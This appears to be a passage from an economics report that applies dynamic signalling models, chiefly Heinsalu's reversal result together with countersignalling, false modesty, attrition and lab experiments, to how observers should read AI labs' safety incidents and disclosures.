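Both reactions would be weaker if some incidents happened regardless of effort. If d were 0.5 instead of 0, receivers would expect between 0.5 and 2.5 incidents a year from any lab. An early incident could multiply the odds by at most 5, raising a belief of 0.5 to 0.83. An incident under scrutiny would divide the odds by 5, lowering a belief of 0.83 to 0.5. The reversal would remain, but neither incident would make receivers certain.

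Heinsalu mentions two scandals that coincided with a rise in popularity. Bill Clinton's approval rating rose from 63% to 73% over five days in December 1998, during which the House of Representatives passed two articles of impeachment. Rob Ford, then mayor of Toronto, rose from 39% to 44% around the time the police chief confirmed the existence of a video of Ford smoking crack cocaine. These cases show that a scandal need not hurt popularity, but they are weak evidence for this mechanism. Approval differs from a belief about someone's type, voters may have been reacting against the accusers, and nobody measured how hard either man had been trying to avoid scandal beforehand.

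### Reputations that stay wrong

In the worked example, 664 of every 1,000 low-cost labs start at a belief of 0.5, end up at 0.4 and stay there, so most low-cost labs' reputations move in the wrong direction.

An insider cannot fix this, even a low-cost one that would gain enormously from proving its type. Such an insider could work at full effort for years without an incident, but receivers expect no effort from either type, so they would attribute its clean record to luck.

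In many other models, false reputations wear off. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player who is either committed to one way of behaving or imitating it for gain. Others observe the player's actions imperfectly. Once they are nearly convinced that the player is committed, a single bad result hardly changes their opinion, so an imitator keeps allowing itself small lapses. Over time, the results reveal the imitation. Doubt about the player's type can last only if both types end up behaving alike. Heinsalu's insiders do, so their reputations can stay wrong.

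Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of long-run reputation should include some way to renew uncertainty about types, such as letting types change occasionally. Types are fixed in Heinsalu's model. If a lab's safety costs could change with its staff or technology, receivers would have reason to revise an old belief even after they had stopped learning from incidents.

When d is zero, the only lasting error is to underrate a lab. A high-cost lab under scrutiny can be overrated for a while, but it will eventually have a second incident, and its chance of going three years without one is about 0.25%. It can stay overrated permanently only if d is positive, because scrutiny then ends once belief is high enough. For example, if d is 0.02 and scrutiny begins at a belief of 0.9 and ends at 0.98, a lab needs about ten months without an incident for the scrutiny to end. A high-cost lab that makes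 no effort has an 18% chance of lasting that long, after which receivers would permanently think it almost certainly low-cost. A low-cost lab making full effort would have nearly a 2% chance of an unavoidable incident in that time, which could leave it tainted.

Receivers' beliefs are still right on average. In the worked example, the belief about a low-cost lab has a 66.4% chance of ending at 0.4 and a 33.6% chance of climbing towards 1, averaging about 0.60. The belief about a high-cost lab nearly always ends at 0.4 and very occasionally at 0, averaging just below 0.40. Across equal numbers of both types, the average belief is 0.5, the same as at the start.

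Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that this holds generally. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5, and a fair one with probability 1/6. If the die is loaded, one throw still has an 80% chance of showing another number, which would lower Alice's estimate to about 9.6%. A five would raise it to nearly 12%, so her average estimate after one throw is 10.06%, slightly closer to the truth. Similarly, most of the low-cost labs lose some credit, but a minority gain enough to raise the average.

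The belief that a lab is low-cost ends up high after events that low-cost labs produce more often, so low-cost labs are over-represented among those with high reputations. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) shows a stronger result, which covers the whole range of outcomes as well as the average. For any given level of belief, a low-cost lab is at least as likely to end above it as a lab of unknown type. In the worked example, the chance of ending above 0.4 is 34% for a low-cost lab and 17% for a lab picked at random.

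Francetich and Kreps also show that there is a limit to how badly inference can mislead. If a lab is low-cost and receivers initially assign that a probability of 0.5, the chance that their belief is below 0.01 at any given later time is at most ln(0.5)/ln(0.01), or about 15%, however the evidence arrives. These results don't protect receivers who misjudge how each type behaves. If they took every early incident as a sign of high cost, their beliefs would also move in the wrong direction on average.

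### Reversal and fading

A signal can also become less useful without its meaning reversing. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on it for show. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their skill at gaming the measure and less about their natural behaviour. Showing the same actions to more observers can by itself make them less informative to those who were already watching.

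If incidents faded in this way as evidence of a lab's type, the number by which an incident multiplies the odds would drift towards 1, perhaps from 1/5 to 1/2 and then to 9/10. An observer who kept using the old figure would overreact to each incident but would still be right to lower their belief in the lab. In Heinsalu's example, the number goes from 39 to 0, so an observer who kept using the old figure after the first incident would raise their belief when it should fall to zero.

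The causes also differ. In Frankel and Kartik's model, information about natural behaviour declines because something outside the sender changes, such as the stakes rising or the measure becoming easier to manipulate. Heinsalu's reversal happens under constant rules and needs only one incident. Incidents can also remain strong evidence throughout. Pooling early incidents with those under scrutiny could still show little overall link between incidents and type, because the two kinds indicate opposite types, so a weak link does not show that incidents are uninformative.

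## Where the result fails

Heinsalu's high-cost sender works harder only for a time, and even that depends on several features of the model.

### Effort over the whole game

In the worked example, the high-cost lab works for at most about two and a half months, while a low-cost lab that has an early incident works at full effort forever.

Heinsalu compares the two labs by their expected discounted effort, which averages over luck and discounts later effort at the same rate as later rewards. If a year of full effort now counts as roughly 1, the low-cost lab's total is about 34 and the high-cost lab's is about 0.2.

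Heinsalu argues that the low-cost type's total must usually be larger. Otherwise the high-cost type could copy the low-cost type's behaviour at no extra cost. Receivers' beliefs about it would then rise on average, as they do for a low-cost sender, so it would gain by copying. Heinsalu notes that the argument could fail if the sender's reward depended strongly on how widely its reputation might vary.

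The manuscript also gives formulas for the two totals, but the high-cost type's contains a slip. It uses λ as the arrival rate of incidents, as if that type made no effort, when the rate should be λ(1 − e). The slip understates the high-cost type's effort, and correcting it makes Heinsalu's proof fail as written. The 0.2 above uses the corrected rate.

If cost is proportional to effort, as in both of Heinsalu's numerical examples, a simpler proof works without the formulas or the qualification. It applies the two lines of algebra from Spence's model to whole plans, which set the sender's effort at every belief. A plan produces the same incidents whichever type follows it, so it brings both types the same average reward. The rewards cancel again, and the low-cost type's total effort is at least as large as the high-cost type's, so the standard prediction holds for the game as a whole even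 though it fails at particular moments.

The result holds only on average. In the worked example, 664 of every 1,000 low-cost labs become insiders without ever making any effort, while every high-cost lab makes some. A typical high-cost lab therefore does more safety work than a typical low-cost one, even in the long run. The average is higher for low-cost labs only because of the effort made by the other 336.

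### Belief has to fall suddenly

Incidents are sudden, but other evidence about effort arrives gradually. Economists often model gradual evidence with Brownian noise, a continuous stream of tiny random shocks that blurs what receivers see. Heinsalu states that the reversal cannot occur under Brownian noise. Heinsalu leaves the proof out of the paper but offers it on request, describing it as a coupling argument on the continuous paths of belief.

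One such argument compares two copies of the same high-cost sender, one of which starts with a better reputation. If that copy always matches the other's effort, it has the same costs and gets a higher reward until the two reputations meet, if they ever do. From then on, both copies have the same prospects. Belief moves continuously, so the worse reputation cannot overtake the better one without first equalling it. A better reputation is therefore always worth at least as much to the sender as a worse one. But a high-cost sender works harder than a low-cost one only when a better reputation would leave it worse off, so under Brownian noise the high-cost sender never works harder.

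In the worked example, entering scrutiny at a belief of 0.6 is worth 0.04 to the high-cost lab, while being an insider at a belief of 0.4 is worth 0.99. Scrutiny is worse only because an incident takes belief straight to 0. If belief fell gradually instead, a lab under scrutiny could idle while belief fell from 0.6 to 0.4, earn more than an insider on the way down, and then stay at 0.4 as an insider.

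This rules out some familiar signals. Heinsalu, in *Luck and repetition in signalling*, notes that grades are often normally distributed, and a running average of grades behaves more like Brownian noise than like a series of scandals. Dilmé (2014), in *Dynamic Quality Signaling with Hidden Actions*, studied Brownian noise with a model in which a firm's owner works to improve its visible results before selling it. Only owners of high-quality firms make an effort in that model, but Dilmé assumed this for simplicity by making effort infinitely costly for the others, so the model doesn't independently test Heinsalu's claim.

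### Effort has to prevent events

The signal can also be a good event that effort makes more frequent, such as a breakthrough in safety research. Heinsalu reports that in this case the high-cost type never works harder than the low-cost type. The proof is in a 2017 companion working paper, *Signalling with breakthroughs*. EconPapers' catalogue page, *Details about Sander Heinsalu*, does not list it.

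Heinsalu admits finding no simple intuition for the difference, but one special case is easy to follow. Suppose breakthroughs never happen without effort, and the high-cost sender works only at beliefs where receivers expect it to work harder than the low-cost one. At those beliefs, a breakthrough suggests high costs, so it lowers the sender's reputation, and a period without one raises it. The sender can therefore keep at least its current reputation by doing nothing.

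The sender would benefit from working only if a worse reputation led to something better. That cannot happen, because the sender's reputation could recover only through quiet periods, which would return it to its earlier level. But when effort prevents incidents, doing nothing leads to scrutiny, so the high-cost sender has to work to avoid it.

There is little sign that other economists have checked either impossibility result. RePEc's page on Sander Heinsalu lists three papers that cite the 2017 article, but RePEc's citation data cover only a minority of publications.

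### The high-cost type has to give up under scrutiny

The reversal requires a scrutiny phase in which the high-cost type gives up, even when its reputation is almost perfect and it has the most to lose.

If d and the worst yearly reward are both zero, the high-cost type gives up only if a year of effort costs it at least λ/(r + λ) times the best yearly reward. An idle sender with a near-perfect reputation gets the best yearly reward until its next incident, and this stream of rewards is worth the best yearly reward divided by (r + λ). Full effort would protect that value by preventing incidents, which otherwise arrive at rate λ.

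In the worked example, this minimum is about 0.995, nearly all of the best reward. Heinsalu's stricter conditions imply that λ > r, so the minimum is always more than half of the best reward. A lab whose safety costs are twice its rival's could still fall well below the minimum, and the four-phase pattern would not hold.

### Causing an incident on purpose

The model assumes that senders cannot cause incidents. If a lab could cause one at no cost, perhaps by leaking an embarrassing failure, the low-cost lab in the worked example would do so immediately, because it gains so much from an early incident. Receivers who understood this would treat a lab without an incident as high-cost, and the equilibrium would collapse. Making incidents costly to cause would hardly help, because the low-cost lab would accept a cost of up to about 58 for one, when the best possible reward is 1 a year.

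The gain is this large because the lab is patient and the reward is tiny until receivers are almost certain.

Heinsalu's second numerical example changes both features. The discount rate is 1, the yearly reward equals the belief, and λ is 3.3. A year of full effort costs the low-cost type 0.4 and the high-cost type 33/43, or about 0.77. An insider now gets a reasonable reward for no effort, and the low-cost sender has less to gain from years of hard work under scrutiny. Heinsalu reports that an early incident slightly lowers this sender's value, so the sender would not cause one even at no cost. But the loss is too small to be worth preventing, so the sender still makes no effort early on.

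With the published numbers, this holds only near the top of the early-career range. If the sender becomes an insider at a belief of 0.4, then just above that level an incident would raise the low-cost sender's value from 0.40 to about 0.48, so that sender would still want to cause one. Raising its unit cost from 0.4 to 0.5 fixes the example, because an incident then lowers its value to about 0.38. Heinsalu's general point still holds, but an equilibrium survives free incidents only if scrutiny is slightly unattractive even to the low-cost sender.

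### The same conditions allow other equilibria

The five conditions for the reversal allow many versions of it, but they also allow an equilibrium with no effort and a conventional one in which only the low-cost type ever makes an effort. Heinsalu shows that the conventional equilibrium needs only two of the five, the conditions on behaviour under scrutiny.

With the costs and rewards of the worked example, an incident at a belief of 0.5 could therefore have three different effects:

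- If receivers expect no effort from either type, belief stays at 0.5.
- If they expect effort only from the low-cost lab, belief falls to 0.
- If they expect the reversal, belief rises to about 0.975.

The model does not determine which of these expectations receivers hold. Interpreting an incident therefore requires evidence about how each type of lab behaves, as well as knowledge of the lab's costs and rewards.

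Heinsalu suggests that if signalling effort benefits society, the reversal may be fairer, because both types make some effort, whereas only the low-cost type does in the conventional equilibrium. But in the worked example, the conventional equilibrium produces about three times as much safety work, so it is better if the goal is more safety work. Starting from a belief of 0.5, moving from the conventional equilibrium to the reversal lowers the low-cost lab's discounted effort from 100 to about 34 and raises the high-cost lab's only from 0 to 0.2.

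### What the sender knows and what receivers reward

The result fails if a lab does not know whether its safety costs are high or low. High-cost and low-cost labs would then have the same information, so they would choose the same level of safety effort.

Receivers also have to reward mainly the sender's type, as voters do in the politician example. If they rewarded only the effort they expected from the sender, insiders would get nothing, because receivers expect no effort from them. The high-cost type would then have no reason to work towards insider status. Heinsalu thinks a reversal might still be possible if the two types' rates of unavoidable incidents differed enough, but leaves the question open.

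### Changes the result can survive

Heinsalu shows that the reversal can still hold under small changes to the model. Receivers' rewards may depend slightly on expected effort, actual effort or the incidents themselves, and a little continuous noise may accompany the incidents. Heinsalu also expects similar results with more than two types if most senders cluster around two cost levels, but does not prove it.

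The two types may also differ slightly in how many unavoidable incidents they have. Incidents then reveal some information about a sender's type even when neither type works, so insiders' reputations no longer stay fixed. If low-cost senders have fewer unavoidable incidents, an insider's reputation stays near the lower threshold, and an incident either lowers it slightly or puts the sender under scrutiny. The reversal still holds if low-cost senders have slightly more unavoidable incidents than high-cost ones.

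These results do not establish how small the changes must be. They also require the conditions for the reversal to hold with some slack. Neither numerical example has this slack, because the high-cost type's cost is exactly the minimum, but a slightly higher cost would provide it.

Even a small direct harm from each incident can make the result fail. In the worked example, full effort costs the low-cost lab 0.1 a year and prevents two incidents, so a fine of more than 0.05 per incident, a twentieth of the best yearly reward, would make work worthwhile for low-cost insiders. High-cost insiders would still idle, so incidents would become evidence of high costs and insider status would no longer be stable.

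The table lists the main conditions for the four-phase pattern.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Belief can fall suddenly | The high-cost type never works harder |
| Effort prevents events rather than producing them | The high-cost type never works harder |
| An early incident leads to scrutiny | The high-cost type has no reason to avoid a better reputation |
| The high-cost type's costs are high enough for it to give up under scrutiny | It keeps working at high beliefs, and the pattern breaks down |
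| The low-cost type cannot gain by causing incidents | It causes one immediately, and the pattern breaks down |
| Incidents do little direct harm | Low-cost insiders start working, and insider status is no longer stable |
| The sender knows its type | Both types make the same effort |
| Receivers mainly reward type | If they reward only expected effort, a reversal may not exist |
| Receivers expect the reversal | Neither type works, or only the low-cost type does |

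## Other theories of who signals more, and when

Heinsalu's low-cost sender does not signal early on because it can make up for this later. Economists have found several other reasons why the best senders might signal less than worse ones, and why signalling might rise and fall over time. Some of these effects would look just like Heinsalu's reversal in a single year's data.

### Countersignalling

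*Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) notes that mediocre students answer a teacher's easy questions while the best students are embarrassed to, and that the newly rich flaunt their wealth more than the old rich do. Its explanation works only if there are three types of sender and receivers also learn about the sender from another source.

Suppose that labs are weak, middling or strong at safety, in equal numbers, and that receivers would value them at 0, 6 and 10 if they knew each lab's type. Publishing a detailed safety report costs a weak lab 9, a middling lab 0.5 and a strong lab 0.2. The weak lab's cost is high because it has so much work to do first. Receivers also hear about each lab from people who have worked with it, and what they hear is favourable for 10% of weak labs, 50% of middling labs and 90% of strong labs. A lab decides whether to publish without knowing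 what receivers have heard.

If receivers expect only middling labs to publish, they value any lab that publishes at 6. They assume a silent lab is either weak or strong, and value it at 9 if they have heard something favourable about it and at 1 if they haven't.

| Lab | Expected value if silent | Value if it publishes, after costs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.8 | −3 | Silence |
| Middling | 5 | 5.5 | Publish |
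| Strong | 8.2 | 5.8 | Silence |

The receivers' expectation is correct, so this is an equilibrium. A middling lab publishes because it would look weak half the time if it stayed silent. A strong lab stays silent because it can rely on its reputation, and publishing would only make it look middling.

Publishing costs the strong lab least, so single crossing holds. The usual conclusion still fails, as it does in Heinsalu's model, because silence is worth more to the strong lab than to the middling one, so the rewards do not cancel. Heinsalu's low-cost lab does well after idling because its low costs let it work later, whereas the strong lab here does well after staying silent because receivers already have good information about it. Without that information, silence would be worth 5 to every lab, and the strong lab would publish.

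Heinsalu points out that countersignalling also requires at least three types, and that the lowest-cost type never makes less effort than the highest-cost type. In the example, neither makes any effort. A lab with higher costs can therefore make more effort than the lowest-cost lab only if its own costs fall between the lowest and the highest.

A report can also mean opposite things at the same time for labs with different reputations. Publishing raises the value of a lab with a bad reputation from 1 to 6 and lowers the value of a lab with a good reputation from 9 to 6. In Heinsalu's model, by contrast, the meaning of an incident changes over time for a single lab.

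Countersignalling can suppress useful work. In the example, the strong lab would stay silent even if publishing cost it nothing and brought it a direct benefit of up to 2.2. Feltovich and colleagues also find that making a signal harder to send can lead the best senders to use it again. If publishing cost the middling lab 1.5, that lab would prefer silence, and the strong lab could no longer set itself apart by staying silent.

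The theory also allows strong labs to publish. With the original costs, there is another equilibrium in which middling and strong labs both publish and receivers take silence as proof of weakness. Feltovich and colleagues show that adding a fourth, even stronger type can produce "counter-countersignalling", in which the strongest senders signal. Because the theory allows all these outcomes, it is hard to refute with field data, though Feltovich and colleagues did find in an experiment that people can learn to countersignal.

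### False modesty

Harbaugh and To (2018) show in *False Modesty* that good senders may withhold good news even when announcing it is free and nobody can fake it. In Milgrom's account of disclosure, by contrast, senders with good news always reveal it.

In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anyone at 0.4 or above holds a certificate. Receivers also form their own impression, which is favourable with a probability equal to the sender's quality. If nobody shows the certificate, receivers estimate quality at 2/3 after a favourable impression and 1/3 after an unfavourable one. A sender who only just qualifies therefore expects an estimate of about 0.47, and the best sender expects 0.67. If receivers assume that anyone who shows the certificate only just qualified, showing it gives an estimate of 0.4, so every holder hides it.

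This suspicion is reasonable because senders who only just qualify have the least to lose by giving up silence. Common refinements, including the intuitive criterion, do not rule it out. But if receivers had no impression of their own, silence would be worth the same to every sender, and this argument for suspecting the weakest would no longer hold.

Modesty of this kind occurs only when the standard is easy to meet. If the certificate required a quality above 0.5, every qualified sender would show it. Adding a second certificate at 0.6 would have the same effect, because senders above 0.6 would show the new one and a quality of 0.4 would look respectable among the rest. All qualified senders also disclose if receivers start with a low enough opinion of senders.

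Harbaugh and To also show how disclosure can die out. If only senders between 0.4 and 0.7 show the certificate at first, receivers come to associate it with mediocrity, so senders above 0.64 stop showing it. The certificate then looks even worse, and the cutoff falls to 0.56 and then to 0.44, until nobody shows it. If almost all qualified senders had shown it at first, disclosure would instead have spread to all of them.

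The meaning of a disclosure can therefore change without any incident. The change comes from what other senders do, rather than from a lab's own record as in Heinsalu's model, so it would affect the whole industry at once. A lab's safety costs don't matter here, because the lab already has the good result and only decides whether to mention it.

Harbaugh and To counted how often academics with doctorates called themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in 26 economics departments in one US state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 did so in their voicemail greetings, compared with 33 of 121 elsewhere. The gap was wider on course syllabuses, at 1 of 124 compared with 29 of 70. This fits the theory, but departments' own habits could also explain the gap, and the counts cannot show whether anyone left out a title to avoid seeming insecure.

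### Choosing a less informative test

A sender may also be able to choose how informative a test to take. *Signalling with Career Concerns* (Chung and Eső, 2007) describes a drug company manager who has some idea whether a new drug works but isn't sure. The manager can pay for a trial by university researchers or run a less informative one in-house. Investors see the choice and the result, and the manager's pay depends on what they then believe. Later, the manager either stays and earns an amount that depends on whether the drug works, or leaves for a fixed sum.

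In their numerical example, pessimistic managers think the drug has a 1/3 chance of working, undecided managers 1/2, and optimistic managers 2/3. Half of all managers are undecided, and optimists outnumber pessimists by 17 to 7. The university trial gives the right answer two-thirds of the time, and the in-house trial is no better than a coin toss. A manager eventually gets 1 from a working drug and 0 from a useless one, or 1/2 by leaving. In equilibrium, only the undecided choose the university trial.

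| Manager | Pay now, in-house trial | Pay now, university trial | Later gain from learning more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (1/3) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Undecided (1/2) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Optimistic (2/3) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0 |

All three managers would give up some pay now by choosing the university trial, because investors associate it with doubt. This is worthwhile only for the undecided manager, who will stay after a good result and leave after a bad one. The other two would keep to their plans whatever the result.

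Chung and Eső prove that whenever some managers choose the more informative trial and others the less informative one, the second group has better prospects on average. But that group always includes the most pessimistic managers, who do not want the truth to come out. The managers with the best and worst prospects therefore behave alike, as in countersignalling. Countersignalling is only one of several possible equilibria in the model of Feltovich and colleagues, but in Chung and Eső's model every equilibrium that reveals anything has this pattern.

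Both trials cost the same to run in Chung and Eső's model, so it has no high-cost or low-cost type in this report's sense. Its result also depends on senders being unsure of their type, whereas Heinsalu's reversal disappears if senders do not know their type. By Chung and Eső's reasoning, a lab that commissions a demanding outside evaluation may be unsure about its own system and willing to act on the result. A lab that had already decided to release the system whatever the result would not have this reason to choose the better test.

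### When receivers never revise a certainty

*Only Time Will Tell* (Starkov, 2022) studies a sender who can change course at any moment and whose actions receivers see perfectly. One example is a firm that keeps its prices low to convince a regulator that it has competitors. If some low price proved this, a monopolist could charge it briefly, convince the regulator and then raise prices again. So no single action can prove that a sender is the better type.

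The argument assumes that once receivers have ruled out a type, they never reconsider it. Senders can then reveal information only through attrition. Every type starts by doing the same thing, and senders of the worst type drop out at random times, so receivers gradually think better of those who continue.

To see how this could work with labs, suppose there are 100 low-cost labs with a unit cost of 1 and 100 high-cost labs with a unit cost of 2, and the yearly reward equals the receivers' belief. In each of the first three years, 25 high-cost labs drop out, and no lab drops out after that.

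| Year | High-cost labs still working | Belief that a working lab is low-cost | Effort each working lab makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 onwards | 25 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Each year's effort costs a high-cost lab exactly as much as its reward, so the lab is equally willing to continue or to drop out and get nothing. The effort costs low-cost labs half as much, and they always continue. High-cost labs never work harder than low-cost ones, and on average they work less.

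The noiseless example in Heinsalu's preprint gives the opposite result because it lets receivers change their minds after becoming certain. In that example, idling in the first year proved that a lab was low-cost, and a later lapse took that belief from 1 to 0. Starkov's assumption rules out that drop. If receivers had to stay convinced, any lab could idle in the first year and collect a reward of 1 a year forever, worth 10, without making any effort. High-cost labs would idle too, so idling would prove nothing.

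Heinsalu's main model, however, satisfies Starkov's assumption. Under scrutiny, the belief approaches 1 without reaching it, so receivers have not ruled out the high-cost type when an incident occurs. If the belief reaches 0 or 1, Heinsalu keeps it there. Starkov's result does not apply to the main model because receivers cannot see effort. Attrition is therefore more plausible for things outsiders can check, such as whether a lab still publishes a report with every release, while the reversal is more plausible for work they cannot see.

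Starkov defends the assumption by arguing that receivers gather new evidence over time but do not forget the old. Critics object that it can leave a model with no equilibrium, and Starkov accepts that it is less suitable if types change. Labs' safety costs could well change, so it would be odd for regulators to treat one good year as permanent proof.

With more than two types, Starkov needs a further single-crossing condition. Under that condition, only the worst type ever drops out, unless senders reveal information through choices that don't affect their payoffs. Receivers never learn to tell middling senders from strong ones, whereas under countersignalling, silence lets them do so. The outside information in Feltovich and colleagues' model can break Starkov's condition because it makes the gain from signalling smaller for better types.

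Starkov does not claim that attrition occurs in every setting of this kind. The economist Jeroen Swinkels had earlier shown that pooling is the only equilibrium in a version of Spence's education model where education is spread over time and job offers are private.

### Effort that peaks before the reward

In all these theories, the reward for a given reputation stays the same over time. *Dynamic Noisy Signaling* (Heinsalu 2018) lets it vary. If the reward first grows and then shrinks, the sender's effort rises slowly, peaks before the reward does, and then falls quickly.

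The formula for effort in *Spence meets Holmström* (Heinsalu, 2015), the working paper on noisy grades, helps to explain this. Effort today improves the receivers' belief both now and later, so its value depends on all the rewards still to come. Suppose that a small improvement in belief lasts, and that its value rises from 1 in the first year to 4 in the fourth, then falls back to 1 in the seventh. Suppose also that the sender values next year's rewards at 0.8 of this year's.

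| Year | Reward for a better belief that year | Value of improving the belief from that year on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.0 |

Reputation matters most in the fourth year, but the sender works hardest in the second and third because few valuable years remain by the fourth. In the working paper, receivers' beliefs also become harder to change as evidence builds up, which is another reason to work early.

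A lab hoping to win a large contract or influence a pending law might therefore do most of its visible safety work well beforehand and cut back as the decision approached. Both high-cost and low-cost labs would do this, though in the 2015 model better types work harder than worse ones in every period. A fall in effort would show that the remaining reward had shrunk, but it wouldn't reveal anything about the lab's type.

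According to the abstract of the 2018 article, advertising data follow this pattern. *Replication data for: Dynamic Noisy Signaling* (Heinsalu, 2018), an entry in a public data archive, repeats the abstract but does not identify the products, firms or years. Even with those details, the pattern would only weakly support signalling, because firms also advertise to tell people that a product exists. This is most useful early on, so spending could peak before sales even if nobody treated it as evidence of quality.

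### Measures that senders can manipulate

The preceding theories mostly assume that receivers interpret a signal correctly once they know who sent it. But a sender may also distort the measure that receivers use. For example, a lab that scored well on a public safety test could be careful or just good at preparing for that test. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, described earlier, higher stakes would make the second explanation more likely.

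*Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options* (Cetemen and Margaria, 2024) studies signaling when the receiver can also decide how long to wait. In its main example, an established firm knows whether demand is strong or weak. A possible competitor watches the market price, which also moves at random, and decides when to enter or give up. The established firm can produce more to push the price down and make demand look weak.

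If the firm is patient enough, it produces at full capacity whether demand is strong or weak. The competitor knows this and allows for it, but can still learn something from the price, because the same output sells for more when demand is strong. If the competitor is much more patient than the firm, it waits until it is almost certain, and manipulation costs the firm more than it gains. The distortion therefore depends on how patient each side is relative to the other.

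Manipulation can also backfire. In a second example, a worker's extra effort to win a promotion makes their results more informative, so the employer sets a stricter standard. Cetemen and Margaria show that a sufficiently patient worker would do better on average by committing in advance not to make the extra effort.

In both examples, the two types distort the measure in the same direction, whereas only the high-cost type works in Heinsalu's early-career phase. Cetemen and Margaria also discuss a study of manipulation by Ekmekci and colleagues. The sender in that study may be a type committed to one way of behaving, unlike in Heinsalu's model.

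### Observations that would tell the theories apart

If a researcher finds that the safest labs publish less than some of their rivals, Heinsalu's reversal, countersignalling and false modesty could all explain it. Countersignalling requires a third group of weak labs that also stay silent, but these might be missing from the data, perhaps because they have failed or nobody tracks them.

An incident at one of the quiet labs would help decide between the explanations. Under countersignalling, a quiet lab relies on its reputation, so bad news from outside should do it serious harm. In Heinsalu's early-career phase, the same incident should improve receivers' opinion of the lab, which should then begin to work harder. A high-cost lab should stop working after its own first incident. None of the other theories predicts that the two types will swap places.

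| Theory | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Heinsalu's reversal | After an early incident, low-cost labs start working and high-cost labs stop |
| Countersignalling | Strong labs start publishing if receivers lose their other sources of information |
| False modesty | Labs withhold free, verifiable good news, but reveal it when the standard becomes tougher |
| Choice of test | Labs choose demanding tests when the result could change their own plans |
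| Attrition | Labs drop out one at a time, and those that continue gain credit gradually |
| Timed effort | Both types cut back before the reward for reputation peaks |
| Manipulated measures | Labs do better on tests they can prepare for than on unexpected ones |

Anyone can see whether labs have stopped publishing a particular report, and whether this began after a standard changed. Testing Heinsalu's reversal is harder. It would require records from before and after an incident of work that outsiders normally never see, and evidence of each lab's safety costs from sources other than its disclosures. Staff time and computing budgets might provide some of this, but a large budget could mean either that the lab does a lot of safety work at low cost or that each piece of work is expensive.

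## Laboratory experiments on signalling

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher assigns each participant a type and records every choice, so neither costs nor work are hidden from the researcher. Heinsalu's reversal requires better senders to learn to hold back and receivers to learn to interpret results that depend partly on luck. Existing experiments bear on both requirements.

### Learning to withhold a signal

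Feltovich and colleagues tested countersignalling in 1995, mostly with undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of eight sessions, 16 participants played students, of whom 4 were strong, 8 middling and 4 weak. They drew new types every round. Each student chose a good or a bad grade before learning the result of a separate test. A computer played the employers and paid each student the average productivity of everyone with the same grade and test result, counting strong students as 900, middling ones as 700 and weak ones as 400. A good grade cost weak students 350 and middling students 25, and it gave strong students a bonus of 25.

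In four sessions, the test was informative because strong students always passed, weak students always failed, and middling students passed half the time. In the other four, every student had a 50% chance of passing. In theory, strong students will choose the bad grade when the test is informative, even though they lose the bonus, and the good grade when it is not. Sessions lasted 12 rounds, except for one that stopped after 10.

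| Strong students who chose the bad grade | Informative test | Uninformative test |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–3 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Rounds 10–12 | 21 of 48 (44%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Round 12 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Prediction | 100% | 0% |

Almost nobody countersignalled at first, but just over half of the strong students did by the end. The four sessions with the informative test also differed widely. Over all 12 rounds, strong students chose the bad grade 42% of the time in one session and 4% in another.

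The payoffs help explain the slow learning. Suppose three of the four strong students choose the good grade. If all eight middling students also choose it, the fourth strong student earns 900 with a bad grade and 825 with a good one. If only six middling students do, a middling student with a bad grade will probably pass the test too, and the fourth strong student earns about 800 with a bad grade and 839 with a good one. So a strong student gains from countersignalling alone only if at least seven middling students choose the good grade, which happened in 18 of the 48 rounds. Countersignalling is more profitable when other strong students do it too.

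The difference between the two conditions is statistically significant for strong students in the last three rounds. There is weaker evidence that strong students behaved differently from middling students in the same sessions. Middling students facing the informative test chose the bad grade 25% of the time in those rounds, though theory predicts that they never would. This mistake lost them only about 15 points on average, compared with 242 in the other condition.

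The computer also made learning easier, because the wages it set always reflected what each type had just done. After every round, the experimenters posted how many students of each type had chosen each grade. The experiment therefore shows that some senders can learn to countersignal when receivers interpret their signals correctly, but not that human receivers would do so.

### Effort blurred by luck

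Jeitschko and Normann used human receivers. At the University of Bonn, 160 participants played 40 periods, switching between worker and manager every five periods and meeting a new partner each time. Workers chose an effort between 25 and 65. The least costly effort was 40 for a weak worker and 50 for a strong one, and deviating from that level cost half the square of the distance. Each extra unit of effort therefore cost the weak worker 10 points more than the strong one, so single crossing held. Workers earned 100 points if the manager hired them. Managers earned 100 for hiring a strong worker or rejecting a weak one.

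Managers saw effort exactly in half the sessions and with a random error, usually of a few units, in the others. The experimenters also varied whether one-third or two-thirds of workers were strong. The table gives average effort in the second half of the experiment, when behaviour had mostly settled, with the prediction in brackets.

| Strong workers | What managers saw | Effort of weak workers | Effort of strong workers |
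|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | Exact effort | 44.3 (40.0) | 51.6 (54.1) |
| One-third | Effort with error | 45.2 (42.5) | 52.8 (55.0) |
| Two-thirds | Exact effort | 46.9 (50.0) | 51.0 (50.0) |
| Two-thirds | Effort with error | 45.7 (48.0) | 51.5 (54.0) |

Strong workers, the low-cost type, made more effort on average in every condition, as the standard theory predicts. But weak workers went further beyond their own cheapest level of effort in every condition. Where two-thirds of workers were strong and managers saw effort with error, weak workers exceeded that level by 5.7 units and strong workers by 1.5. Theory predicts this order when strong workers are common, but the opposite when they are rare. Someone who compared workers' sacrifices instead of their effort would have concluded that the high-cost type signalled more. An observer of AI labs could make the same mistake by treating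 the burden of their safety work as a measure of how much they do.

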